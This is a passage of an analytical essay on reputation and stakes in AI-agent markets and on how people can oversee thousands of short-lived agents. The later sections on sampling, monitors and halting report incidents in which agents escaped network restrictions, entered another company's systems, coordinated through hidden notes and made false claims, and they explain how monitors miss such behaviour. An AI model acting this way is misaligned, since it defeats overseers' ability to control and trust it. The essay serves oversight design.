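With α at 0.1, this payoff is about 0.95 per round, compared with 1 under permanent names. Players stay for ten rounds on average, so each loses about half a point in total. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does noticeably better when players can change names freely, the group is large and players occasionally make mistakes. Other players can't tell an honest newcomer from a cheat who has returned under a new name, so treating newcomers better also helps cheats.

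In real communities the dues take many forms. An eBay seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. In one case from the paper, a girl calling herself Kim misled an online support group of about 400 people, mostly parents of premature babies. The group then started checking who its members were, and the suspicion discouraged some genuine newcomers.

α is effectively 1 for an instance that does one job and ends. Even with a permanent name, it would always be a newcomer, with no later rounds in which good behaviour could be rewarded.

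### Why a good reputation can tempt its owner

Agents that last longer face a different problem, which Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, describe with a model of an agent that sells services. These quantities determine whether cheating pays:

- *F*, the agent's average score, from 0 to 1
- *M*, the depth of the record behind that score, also from 0 to 1
- *v*, the volume of business that customers entrust to the agent in one period, which rises with both F and M
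- *f*, the share of v that the agent earns as an honest fee
- *θ*, the share of v that it could take by cheating
- *κR*, the cost of restarting after it cheats

Depth matters because a perfect score from three customers is weaker evidence than the same score from three thousand. In the paper's simulations, v is the square root of F × M, so an agent with a perfect score but a depth of 0.04 attracts a fifth as much business as one with a perfect score and a full record.

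A better reputation brings an agent more business, which also gives it more to steal. Suppose an agent can steal 40% of the money entrusted to it (θ = 0.40) or earn 5% of it honestly (f = 0.05), and a restart costs $500. With $1,000 a month, it earns $50 honestly, and the $400 it could steal would not cover the restart. With $10,000 a month, it earns $500 honestly but could steal $4,000, which leaves $3,500 after the restart. If the agent looks only at the current month, cheating is more profitable once it is entrusted with more than about $1,430 a month.

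A better reputation also promises higher fees in future, which pulls the other way. The balance depends on how much the agent values the future. Let *β* be the value today of a dollar that arrives next month. If reputations change slowly, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting when

θ > f/(1 − β)

With β at 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.50, which is more than θ, so a growing reputation makes this agent more reliable. With β at 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.25, and a growing reputation makes cheating more attractive. Customers could therefore be safe with one agent and at risk with another that has an identical record.

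### How large a stake has to be

A *stake* is money that an agent deposits and loses if it cheats. Let *κS* be the stake as a share of v, and let *a* be the cost per period of tying up each dollar of it. Leaving aside the cost of doing the work well, the payoffs for one period are

cheating: (θ − κS)v − κR
honesty: fv − aκSv

They are equal when

κS = (θ − f − κR/v)/(1 − a)

Suppose v is 1, κR is 0.05 and a is 0.02, with θ and f as before. The threshold is then 0.30/0.98, or about 31% of volume, which is a stake of $3,061 for the agent with $10,000 of business. At that stake, the agent nets $439 whether it cheats or works honestly. Cheating brings in $4,000, less the stake and the $500 restart cost, while honest work brings in $500, less $61 for tying up the stake.

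The full model also includes later periods, which can remove the need for a stake. Suppose reputations barely change from month to month and a new identity attracts only 1% as much business. With β at 0.9, the honest agent's fees are worth $5,000 in total, while cheating once and then starting again honestly is worth about $3,500, so no stake is needed. With β at 0.8, the honest fees are worth $2,500 and cheating is more profitable. The one-period threshold is therefore a cautious figure, suited to customers who cannot tell how much an agent cares about its future.

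Gatta and colleagues also find that, in their simulations, cheating was generally profitable in fewer situations when a cheat had to start again under a new identity than when it kept its old name with a lower score. The long record attached to the old name helps the cheat recover. A platform that catches a cheat should therefore wipe its record as well as lower its score. But starting again hurts a cheat only if customers are wary of newcomers, and that wariness also hurts honest newcomers.

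Stakes also tie up money, which makes extra business less profitable, so honest agents put less effort into quality. The paper recommends the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

The model assumes that a cheat always loses its stake. In practice someone has to notice the cheating, and *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing markets of AI agents, estimates how likely that is for different checks. The hardest case is work that has the right format but the wrong meaning. If *d* is the chance of catching a cheat, and an uncaught cheat keeps its stake and its name, the threshold becomes (θ − f − dκR/v)/(d − a). Here is what the estimates would mean for the same agent:

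| Check | Chance of catching subtly wrong work | Stake needed, as a share of volume |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect detection | 100% | 31% |
| Human review | 70–90% | 35–46% |
| Three runs, of which two must agree | 33–67% | 49–108% |
| Comparing hashes | About 0% | No stake is enough |

Comparing hashes does not catch wrong answers, because the hash matches whatever the agent submitted. Stakes therefore work best where someone can already check the results.

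### Placeholder agents and fake reviews

Real agent markets fall far short of the model's assumption that ratings reflect good service. The largest body of evidence concerns ERC-8004, a standard that lets anyone register an AI agent and rate other people's agents on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every ERC-8004 registration and rating on three blockchains from the standard's launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

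| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Suspect reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

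Most of the registered identities are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% do not link to a file describing the agent. The number of registrations has since grown to more than 550,000 across blockchain-based markets, but it is a poor measure of how many working agents there are.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as suspect when the money in their accounts could be traced to the same source. Shared funding suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, since one company could fund accounts for many independent users. Two other findings also suggest coordination. Just 76 reviewers wrote all the ratings on BNB Smart Chain, and at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task.

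The standard stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can still do so by opening another account. One top rating is enough to lift the median agent's average above 90 out of 100. On Base, that rating costs $0.0027, while the median agent there had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times as much. Sabotage is just as cheap because the standard puts almost no limit on the size of a rating. A single score of about −155,000 would cut the most-rated agent's average from 99.9 to 0, even though it has 1,552 ratings.

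The standard's designers warn against using a simple average and expect other services to filter the ratings. Those services would still depend on the same ratings, and few of the ratings on Base would remain after filtering. Cheap ratings also undermine the deterrent in the *Tempting the Agent* model, because an agent that cheats can buy a new reputation for a few cents.

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority to certify identities, one party can always pose as several, except under unrealistic assumptions. Designers who want an open market can still try to make these Sybil attacks expensive.

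### Ratings based on payments

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use payments instead of reviews in *Anduin*. They collected data on 66 million payments made over 157 days through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web service when requesting it. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

Anduin, their rating system, works outwards from providers that a buyer already pays:

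1. It finds the other customers of those providers.
2. It finds the new providers that those customers also pay.
3. It scores each new provider by how much money connects it to the buyer along these routes.

Suppose a buyer has paid a translation agent $4, and another customer has paid $8 each to that agent and a research agent. The research agent's score is $4, because a chain of payments counts for no more than its smallest payment. If a second customer has paid each agent $1, the best-performing version of Anduin doubles the buyer's $4 because two customers now link the translation agent to the research agent, and the score rises to $8.

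An attacker can invent thousands of customers and have them pay its own agent, losing only the transaction fees. But those customers count toward the agent's score only if they also pay providers that the buyer already uses, and those providers keep the money. Ramji and colleagues prove that a fake provider's score can never exceed what the attacker pays those providers, however many identities it creates.

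They tested the system on 813 buyers who later paid a provider that was new to them. They checked how often each method had ranked that provider first, and how much an attacker would have to spend to reach the top of all 813 buyers' lists:

| Method | Right provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
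| Number of customers in common | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, best version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin predicted buyers' choices about as well as counting shared customers, but was 23 times as expensive to manipulate for first place. That manipulation cost $8,259, or 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent. For a place in the top 25, Anduin was only about 11 times as expensive to manipulate. Targeting a single buyer is cheap, at $291 for the largest one, which had spent $12,612.

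These results show what buyers chose, which may differ from what served them well. About half of the buyer–provider pairs had only one payment between them, so many buyers may have been disappointed and never returned. A buyer with no history gets no ratings, and when several agents share one account, their records get mixed together. The proof also assumes that honest customers have never paid the attacker, so it does not cover an agent that earns a good reputation honestly and then exploits it, the case that worries Gatta and colleagues.

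*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a payment system that limits the damage from easily replaced agents by capping how much money is at risk. Each link between agents has a fixed amount of trust, and a payment goes through only if a chain of links has enough unused trust to cover it. That trust becomes available again if the result is good and is used up if it is bad. If honest agents extend a total of $20 of trust to a group of cheats, the honest agents can have at most $20 at risk with that group at any time, even if the group creates thousands of identities. However, approving a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21, which is several times the median x402 payment.

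### Fees, stakes, principals and pooled records

An *entry fee* makes dues explicit. Nobody has to judge whether an agent misbehaved, because every new name costs the same. But a fee that deters the rich can exclude everyone else. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which wealthy players value money a hundredth as much as poor ones do. A player gains 1 point by defecting, so a fee that deters a wealthy player must be worth about 100 points to a poor one. Joining for ten rounds is worth only about 10 points, so the poor players stay out.

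A stake costs an honest agent less, since it gets the money back, but someone has to decide when an agent loses it. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) lists other things an agent could put at risk, including computing time and its own payment, which a third party would hold in *escrow* until someone had verified the work. Escrow suits large jobs better than small ones. Ramji and colleagues point out that an evaluator may charge a minimum of $1 when the typical payment is one cent.

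Tying each agent to its principal attacks whitewashing directly, because the record follows the principal to every new agent. The principal does not have to be named in public. Friedman and Resnick propose giving each person a single pseudonym for each marketplace or forum, which they compare to signing through carbon paper:

1. A person writes a new pseudonym on a letter and seals it in an envelope with carbon paper.
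2. An intermediary checks who the person is and that they have not asked before.
3. The intermediary signs the outside of the envelope, and the signature goes through to the letter.
4. The person opens the envelope and uses the signed letter to prove that the pseudonym is their only one.

The intermediary knows who has a pseudonym but not which pseudonym belongs to whom. In their model, this restores full cooperation without excluding the poor, although people could still borrow each other's identities. A person with 10,000 instances would have one record to protect. Xiong and colleagues similarly recommend limiting the influence of each principal instead of each account. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also proposes linking an agent's code to its user and keeping separate scores for different kinds of work, so that an agent can't use a good reputation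 in one field to cheat in another.

*Pooled records* let agents learn from each other's experience. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, describe Cairn, a service that agents consult before using a tool, data source or other agent, and update afterwards. It reports a confidence level, *c*, along with each score:

score = c × average rating + (1 − c) × 0.5

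A new agent starts with a score of 0.5 and zero confidence, so other agents can distinguish it from an agent with a mediocre record. One rating of zero lowers its score only to 0.458. Ratings lose half their weight every three days, which keeps scores current but also lets an offender recover by waiting.

In simulations, Cairn reliably identified bad agents until honest raters lost their majority, then failed abruptly. In an open market, a Sybil attacker can buy a majority cheaply. Detection also collapsed when agents refused to use others with low scores, because they gathered no new evidence about the agents they avoided. On a scale where 1 means finding every liar with no false alarms, detection scored 1.00 when agents chose at random and 0.07 when they avoided low scorers.

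### Subagents inside one company

The payroll company creates all its own instances, so A cannot whitewash its record or invent reviewers. It also can't lose an income it never had. The remedies therefore work differently there:

| Remedy | Effect on outside agents | Use for the company's own subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Makes each new name expensive | None, since the company would pay itself |
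| Stake | Takes money from an agent caught cheating | None for the same reason, though holding back results until someone checks them is useful |
| Tie to a principal | Carries a bad record over to new agents | Links each brief to a person or team that can answer for it |
| Pooled records | Warn others about bad work | Help staff choose models, briefs and tools |

Deterrence could still work on people and suppliers. A team that wrote a careless brief will still be there next month, and the company could require approval for more or fewer of the team's deletions, depending on its record. If the company hires another firm's agent to find unused servers, it can hold back part of the fee until the next monthly pay run has succeeded, so that the firm has money at risk even if its agent instances run only briefly.

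Pooled records are easier to trust inside the company than in an open market, because outsiders cannot submit ratings. Timing the ratings is harder. B approved A's list, so a rating at the end of the job would have been good, but the payroll failed days later. Someone would have to trace the failure back to that job and correct the rating, or the record would still count in favour of using the same 48-hour rule in the next clean-up. If staff then stop using a set-up with a bad record, they should still give its replacement a few carefully checked jobs to find out whether the problem has gone away.

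## Can people oversee thousands of short-lived agents?

Staff can check a few jobs carefully, but a large run produces far more than they can read. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages. Reading them at ten seconds each would take 7,500 hours, or about four years of full-time work. About 85 people would have had to read without a break to keep pace with the agents over 88 hours. The messages were only a small part of what the agents wrote, and one person reading all 130 billion tokens at 250 words a minute would need about 6.5 million hours.

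OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains how the company controls its models from training to public release. The volume of work is one of OpenAI's reasons for keeping tight controls on research, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). During training, huge numbers of actions go ahead without a person looking at each one. Research can also involve larger set-ups than the public uses, such as the 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents OpenAI cites.

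### What a random sample finds

Suppose five of the 2.7 million messages matter, perhaps because they show that an agent has entered another company's systems. If a reviewer reads a random share *s* of the messages, the chance of finding at least one of the five is

1 − (1 − s)⁵

The chance of finding all five is s⁵. Here is what different amounts of reading would achieve:

| Share of messages read | Reading time | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding all five |
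|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75 hours | 5% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10% | 750 hours | 41% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 45% | 3,375 hours | 95% | 2% |
| 99% | 7,425 hours | Almost 100% | 95% |

The last column matters if a reviewer can recognise the problem only by seeing all five messages together.

Random samples are better for estimating how common a fault is. If a reviewer reads 1,000 random messages and finds nothing wrong, the fault rate is probably below 0.3%. But 0.3% of 2.7 million messages is 8,100, so thousands could still be faulty.

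### Approving only what cannot be undone

A company can let agents do anything reversible and ask a person to approve the rest. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a similar arrangement on the Amazon team that runs the service behind Kiro, the coding agent in the outage dispute. When an alarm goes off, a dispatcher program starts a new agent session for that one ticket. The session investigates with read-only access to Amazon's cloud accounts and posts a diagnosis. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data, and the team can hold the others for approval.

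One alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. The agent posted its diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, with the evidence and a recommended next step. The engineer on call only had to read it and decide whether to escalate the problem or fix a bug.

How many agents one person can oversee by approving their tool calls depends on how many calls need approval. Suppose each agent makes 100 tool calls a day and each approval takes two minutes. If 3.1% of calls need approval, someone with six hours a day for the job can handle 58 agents. If one call in a thousand needs it, the same person can handle 1,800. Overseeing 10,000 agents would take about 170 people in the first case and six in the second.

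Finding the cause of an alarm mostly involves reading, but agents that build software change files constantly, so a much larger share of their calls could need approval. Reading can also do harm, because it can expose private data and it supplies the facts behind later actions. A's weekend check only read data. Someone asked to approve C's deletion would have seen a server on an approved list and probably agreed. A person who approves hundreds of such requests a week may also stop examining them, which is how Elish's moral crumple zones arise.

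Somarouthu is describing the team's own product, so the article is better evidence that the arrangement can work than of how often the diagnoses are right. The team also stores each correction an engineer makes and gives it to every later session, so a wrong correction could mislead all of them.

### Reading the riskiest work first

Reviewers are much more likely to find important messages if a risk score helps them choose what to read. Suppose the score has a 60% chance of placing each important message in the top 1%. Reading that 1% would still take 75 hours, but the chance of finding at least one of the five would rise from 5% to 99%. This assumes that the score misses each message independently. If all five are of a kind that nobody thought to look for, the score will probably miss them all.

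Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads", and that its staff did not know about the message board its agents were using before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether the close monitoring excluded those agents or covered them but missed their messages. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring.

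Anthropic's search for intrusions shows how hard it is to choose which transcripts to examine. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The transcripts included a fourth intrusion, which had happened in January.

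Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including logs from subagents. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or just under 2%. Even at ten seconds each, people would have needed more than 25,000 hours to read them. Claude reviewed them instead, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

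The search found all four again, which is a good sign that it can detect intrusions of that kind. This is weaker evidence that it can detect harm involving no internet access, such as the deletion of an internal server. A Claude reviewer may also share the faults of the Claude agents it reviews. The search came about seven months after the January intrusion, too late to stop the original harm, though a late search can still help the people affected and prevent a repeat.

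### Monitors that read everything

Software can read every agent's work as it happens. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with these layers:

1. *Activation probes*, which look for warning signs in a model's internal activity.
2. A reviewer, which is itself an AI model.
3. An agent that investigates further.
4. A further automated investigation.
5. A response from people.

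Systems like this usually have layers to limit cost. A cheap check can cover everything, and more expensive checks can examine only what it flags. Monitoring on this scale is still expensive, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. Suppose ten out of a million sessions are harmful, and the monitor catches nine of them but also flags one in every thousand harmless sessions. People receive about 1,009 alerts, of which nine are real. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all takes about 168 hours. That is feasible for a small team, but someone who has dismissed a hundred alerts in a row may well dismiss the next one even if it is real.

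OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents produced a manageable number of alerts. IT Brief UK reports about 1,000 moderate alerts and no incidents of the highest severity from tens of millions of *trajectories* (the full sequences of actions that agents took). A low number can mean that little went wrong or that the monitor missed problems. To tell the difference, a company has to test the monitor on cases whose answers it already knows. OpenAI uses recorded incidents and simulated attacks for this, and also audits current work.

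Monitors also depend partly on the reasoning that models write out. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers a model easier to monitor if it writes down an intention to cheat. But as The Next Web reports, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, so a monitor has to check actions too.

### METR's review of Anthropic

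Outsiders can judge a company's monitors only from what the company shows them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the dangers from the company's own models. It describes monitoring after an agent has acted and measures that block actions beforehand. METR reviewed the section on *misalignment*, the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agree that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they attribute this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring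 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed a description of the monitors without testing the monitors themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions.

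If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, the quality of monitoring will matter more as models improve. Coverage matters too, because a monitor cannot flag an agent whose work it never receives. The contents list in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* includes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

### Relying on the orchestrator's summary

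A manager can read a one-page summary from the orchestrator in minutes, however many instances did the work. But the orchestrator usually has access only to what those instances returned. The payroll company's orchestrator reported a saving, and that report could have been entirely true but incomplete. Subagents can also make false claims, as many of the research agents tested by Lee and colleagues did, and an orchestrator may pass these on.

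The Amazon team makes its agent's reports easier to check. Somarouthu says the agent logs every step and links every claim it posts to the query behind it, so an engineer can pick a few claims and look at the evidence.

Spot checks like these work well when errors are common. Suppose a report makes 200 claims and ten of them are unsupported. A reader who checks 20 claims at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If only one claim is unsupported, the chance is 10%. The reader should therefore start with the claims that would do the most damage if they were false.

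Links do not help the reader notice omissions, because a missing fact has no link. The reader needs a second source for that. At the payroll company, it could be the cloud service's own list of deleted servers, alongside the company's record of what each server did.

### The power to halt

Finding a problem does little good if nobody can stop the agents. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research agent got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

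OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects to every job running a model on the company's research infrastructure. When someone decides to stop or pause a job, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. According to 日本時事新聞, the stop happens in the software that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no off switch. The delay occurs because that software stores its last check of whether the job has permission to run. If Control Room fails, the models' output also stops.

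The difference in speed matters for a large group of agents. At the average rate of the Navier–Stokes run, they would send about 300 messages in 35 seconds and about 77,000 in two and a half hours.

Short-lived instances are in one way easy to halt, because each holds only a small piece of the work. But stopping one achieves little if the orchestrator can start another with the same brief, so a stop order has to apply to the whole job. Staff may also hesitate to stop a run that has cost millions of dollars. If they can pause it, investigate the alert and resume, a false alarm is less expensive.

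A halt cannot restore a deleted server, and C could delete one in much less than 35 seconds. It also works only on agents that the company controls. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- In *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system.
- In *federated governance*, several organisations share an environment and a set of rules, but none controls all the agents.
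- In *open environments*, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

OpenAI's system belongs to the first. If the payroll company's agents work with another firm's, the two firms need to agree beforehand on who can stop the joint job and how quickly the other must respond.

### Reviewing the whole task

Steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to a harmful result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this happened with an internal model that worked on its own for long periods. OpenAI found that checks on single actions were not enough, so it paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the agent's entire trajectory. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.

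To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one of those missed cases, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out and never ran. The low rating therefore reflects the actual outcome, and the same command could have been much more serious if it had run.

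When many agents share a task, someone with the authority to stop the task has to review it as a whole. A, B and C each did what their briefs required, so three monitors, each following one agent's trajectory, could have passed all three.

The reviewer needs to know what the instances together changed or deleted, what private data they opened, and whom they contacted outside the company, which does not require reading everything. Software can collect this information from the trace by following each entry back to the original request. The reviewer then compares it with what the principal wanted. At the payroll company, someone could read a one-page list of servers, with the purpose of each, before C deletes anything.

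Lean can check a mathematical proof, so the reviewer can concentrate on what the agents did to produce it. Reviewing one task at a time would still miss agents on separate tasks leaving each other notes, as OpenAI's agents did, so someone also has to watch any storage that tasks share.

### Whether to ban large swarms

Davenport (2026) argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that large swarms of agents should be illegal. Davenport, who co-wrote a book on agents, thinks one person can track perhaps fewer than ten, and that beyond that number even a group of people could not follow what all the agents were doing. The main example is the Hugging Face incident, in which, by Davenport's count, OpenAI was testing 1,200 agents that exchanged 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them then broke in.

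Davenport also cites a Google DeepMind paper that draws on Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities govern shared resources. The paper treats ease of monitoring as the most important condition for governing a swarm. The DeepMind researchers expect agents to monitor each other but admit that this is an unsolved problem. Davenport thinks people have to do the monitoring and can do it only if there are few enough agents.

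A ban doesn't depend on monitors that may fail, and METR's doubts are a reason to take that advantage seriously. However, the number of agents is a poor measure of how hard they are to oversee. The payroll company used an orchestrator and three subagents, well within Davenport's limit, and still lost its server. In the approval example, one person could handle 58 agents or 1,800, depending on how often the agents needed a decision.

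A ban would also be hard to define. OpenAI intended the agents in the Hugging Face incident to work separately, so a ban on deliberately assembled teams would not have covered them. A limit on how many copies a company may run at once would cover them, but it would also stop a popular service from giving each customer a separate instance. If the law counted only agents that work together, a company could run a thousand groups of nine and combine their results.

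In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, quoted and discussed in Neely (2026), *Agent networks*, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas say that an agent looks like one thing but is a changing combination of models, memories and tools. They expect the intelligence of an agent network to lie mostly in the rules, procedures, precedents and feedback that connect its members. On this view, people govern the network by changing those connections, for example the rules on who may start new instances, which agents may exchange messages, and which actions need approval.

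This approach suits short-lived instances because the rules outlast them, and one rule can apply to 10,000 agents. But agents may get around the rules, as OpenAI's did by leaving each other notes. According to 日本時事新聞, the company now has groups of its strongest models try to break out of its research environment so that staff can find weaknesses first.

Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue that performance does not depend directly on whether a person, an AI or a mixed group fills a role. Neely accepts this for the quality of the work but not for accountability, and wants one named executive to own the whole system, including the connections between agents. Neely also asks who would find out first if the system changed its own configuration.

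Davenport is right that nobody should run more agents than people can control, but the limit should depend on what the agents can do. A regulator could require a company to show that it can halt the whole job and that a named person can review the combined effects before any of them become permanent. A company might meet that test with thousands of agents searching for a proof in a sealed environment, but might struggle to meet it with ten agents that can delete live servers.
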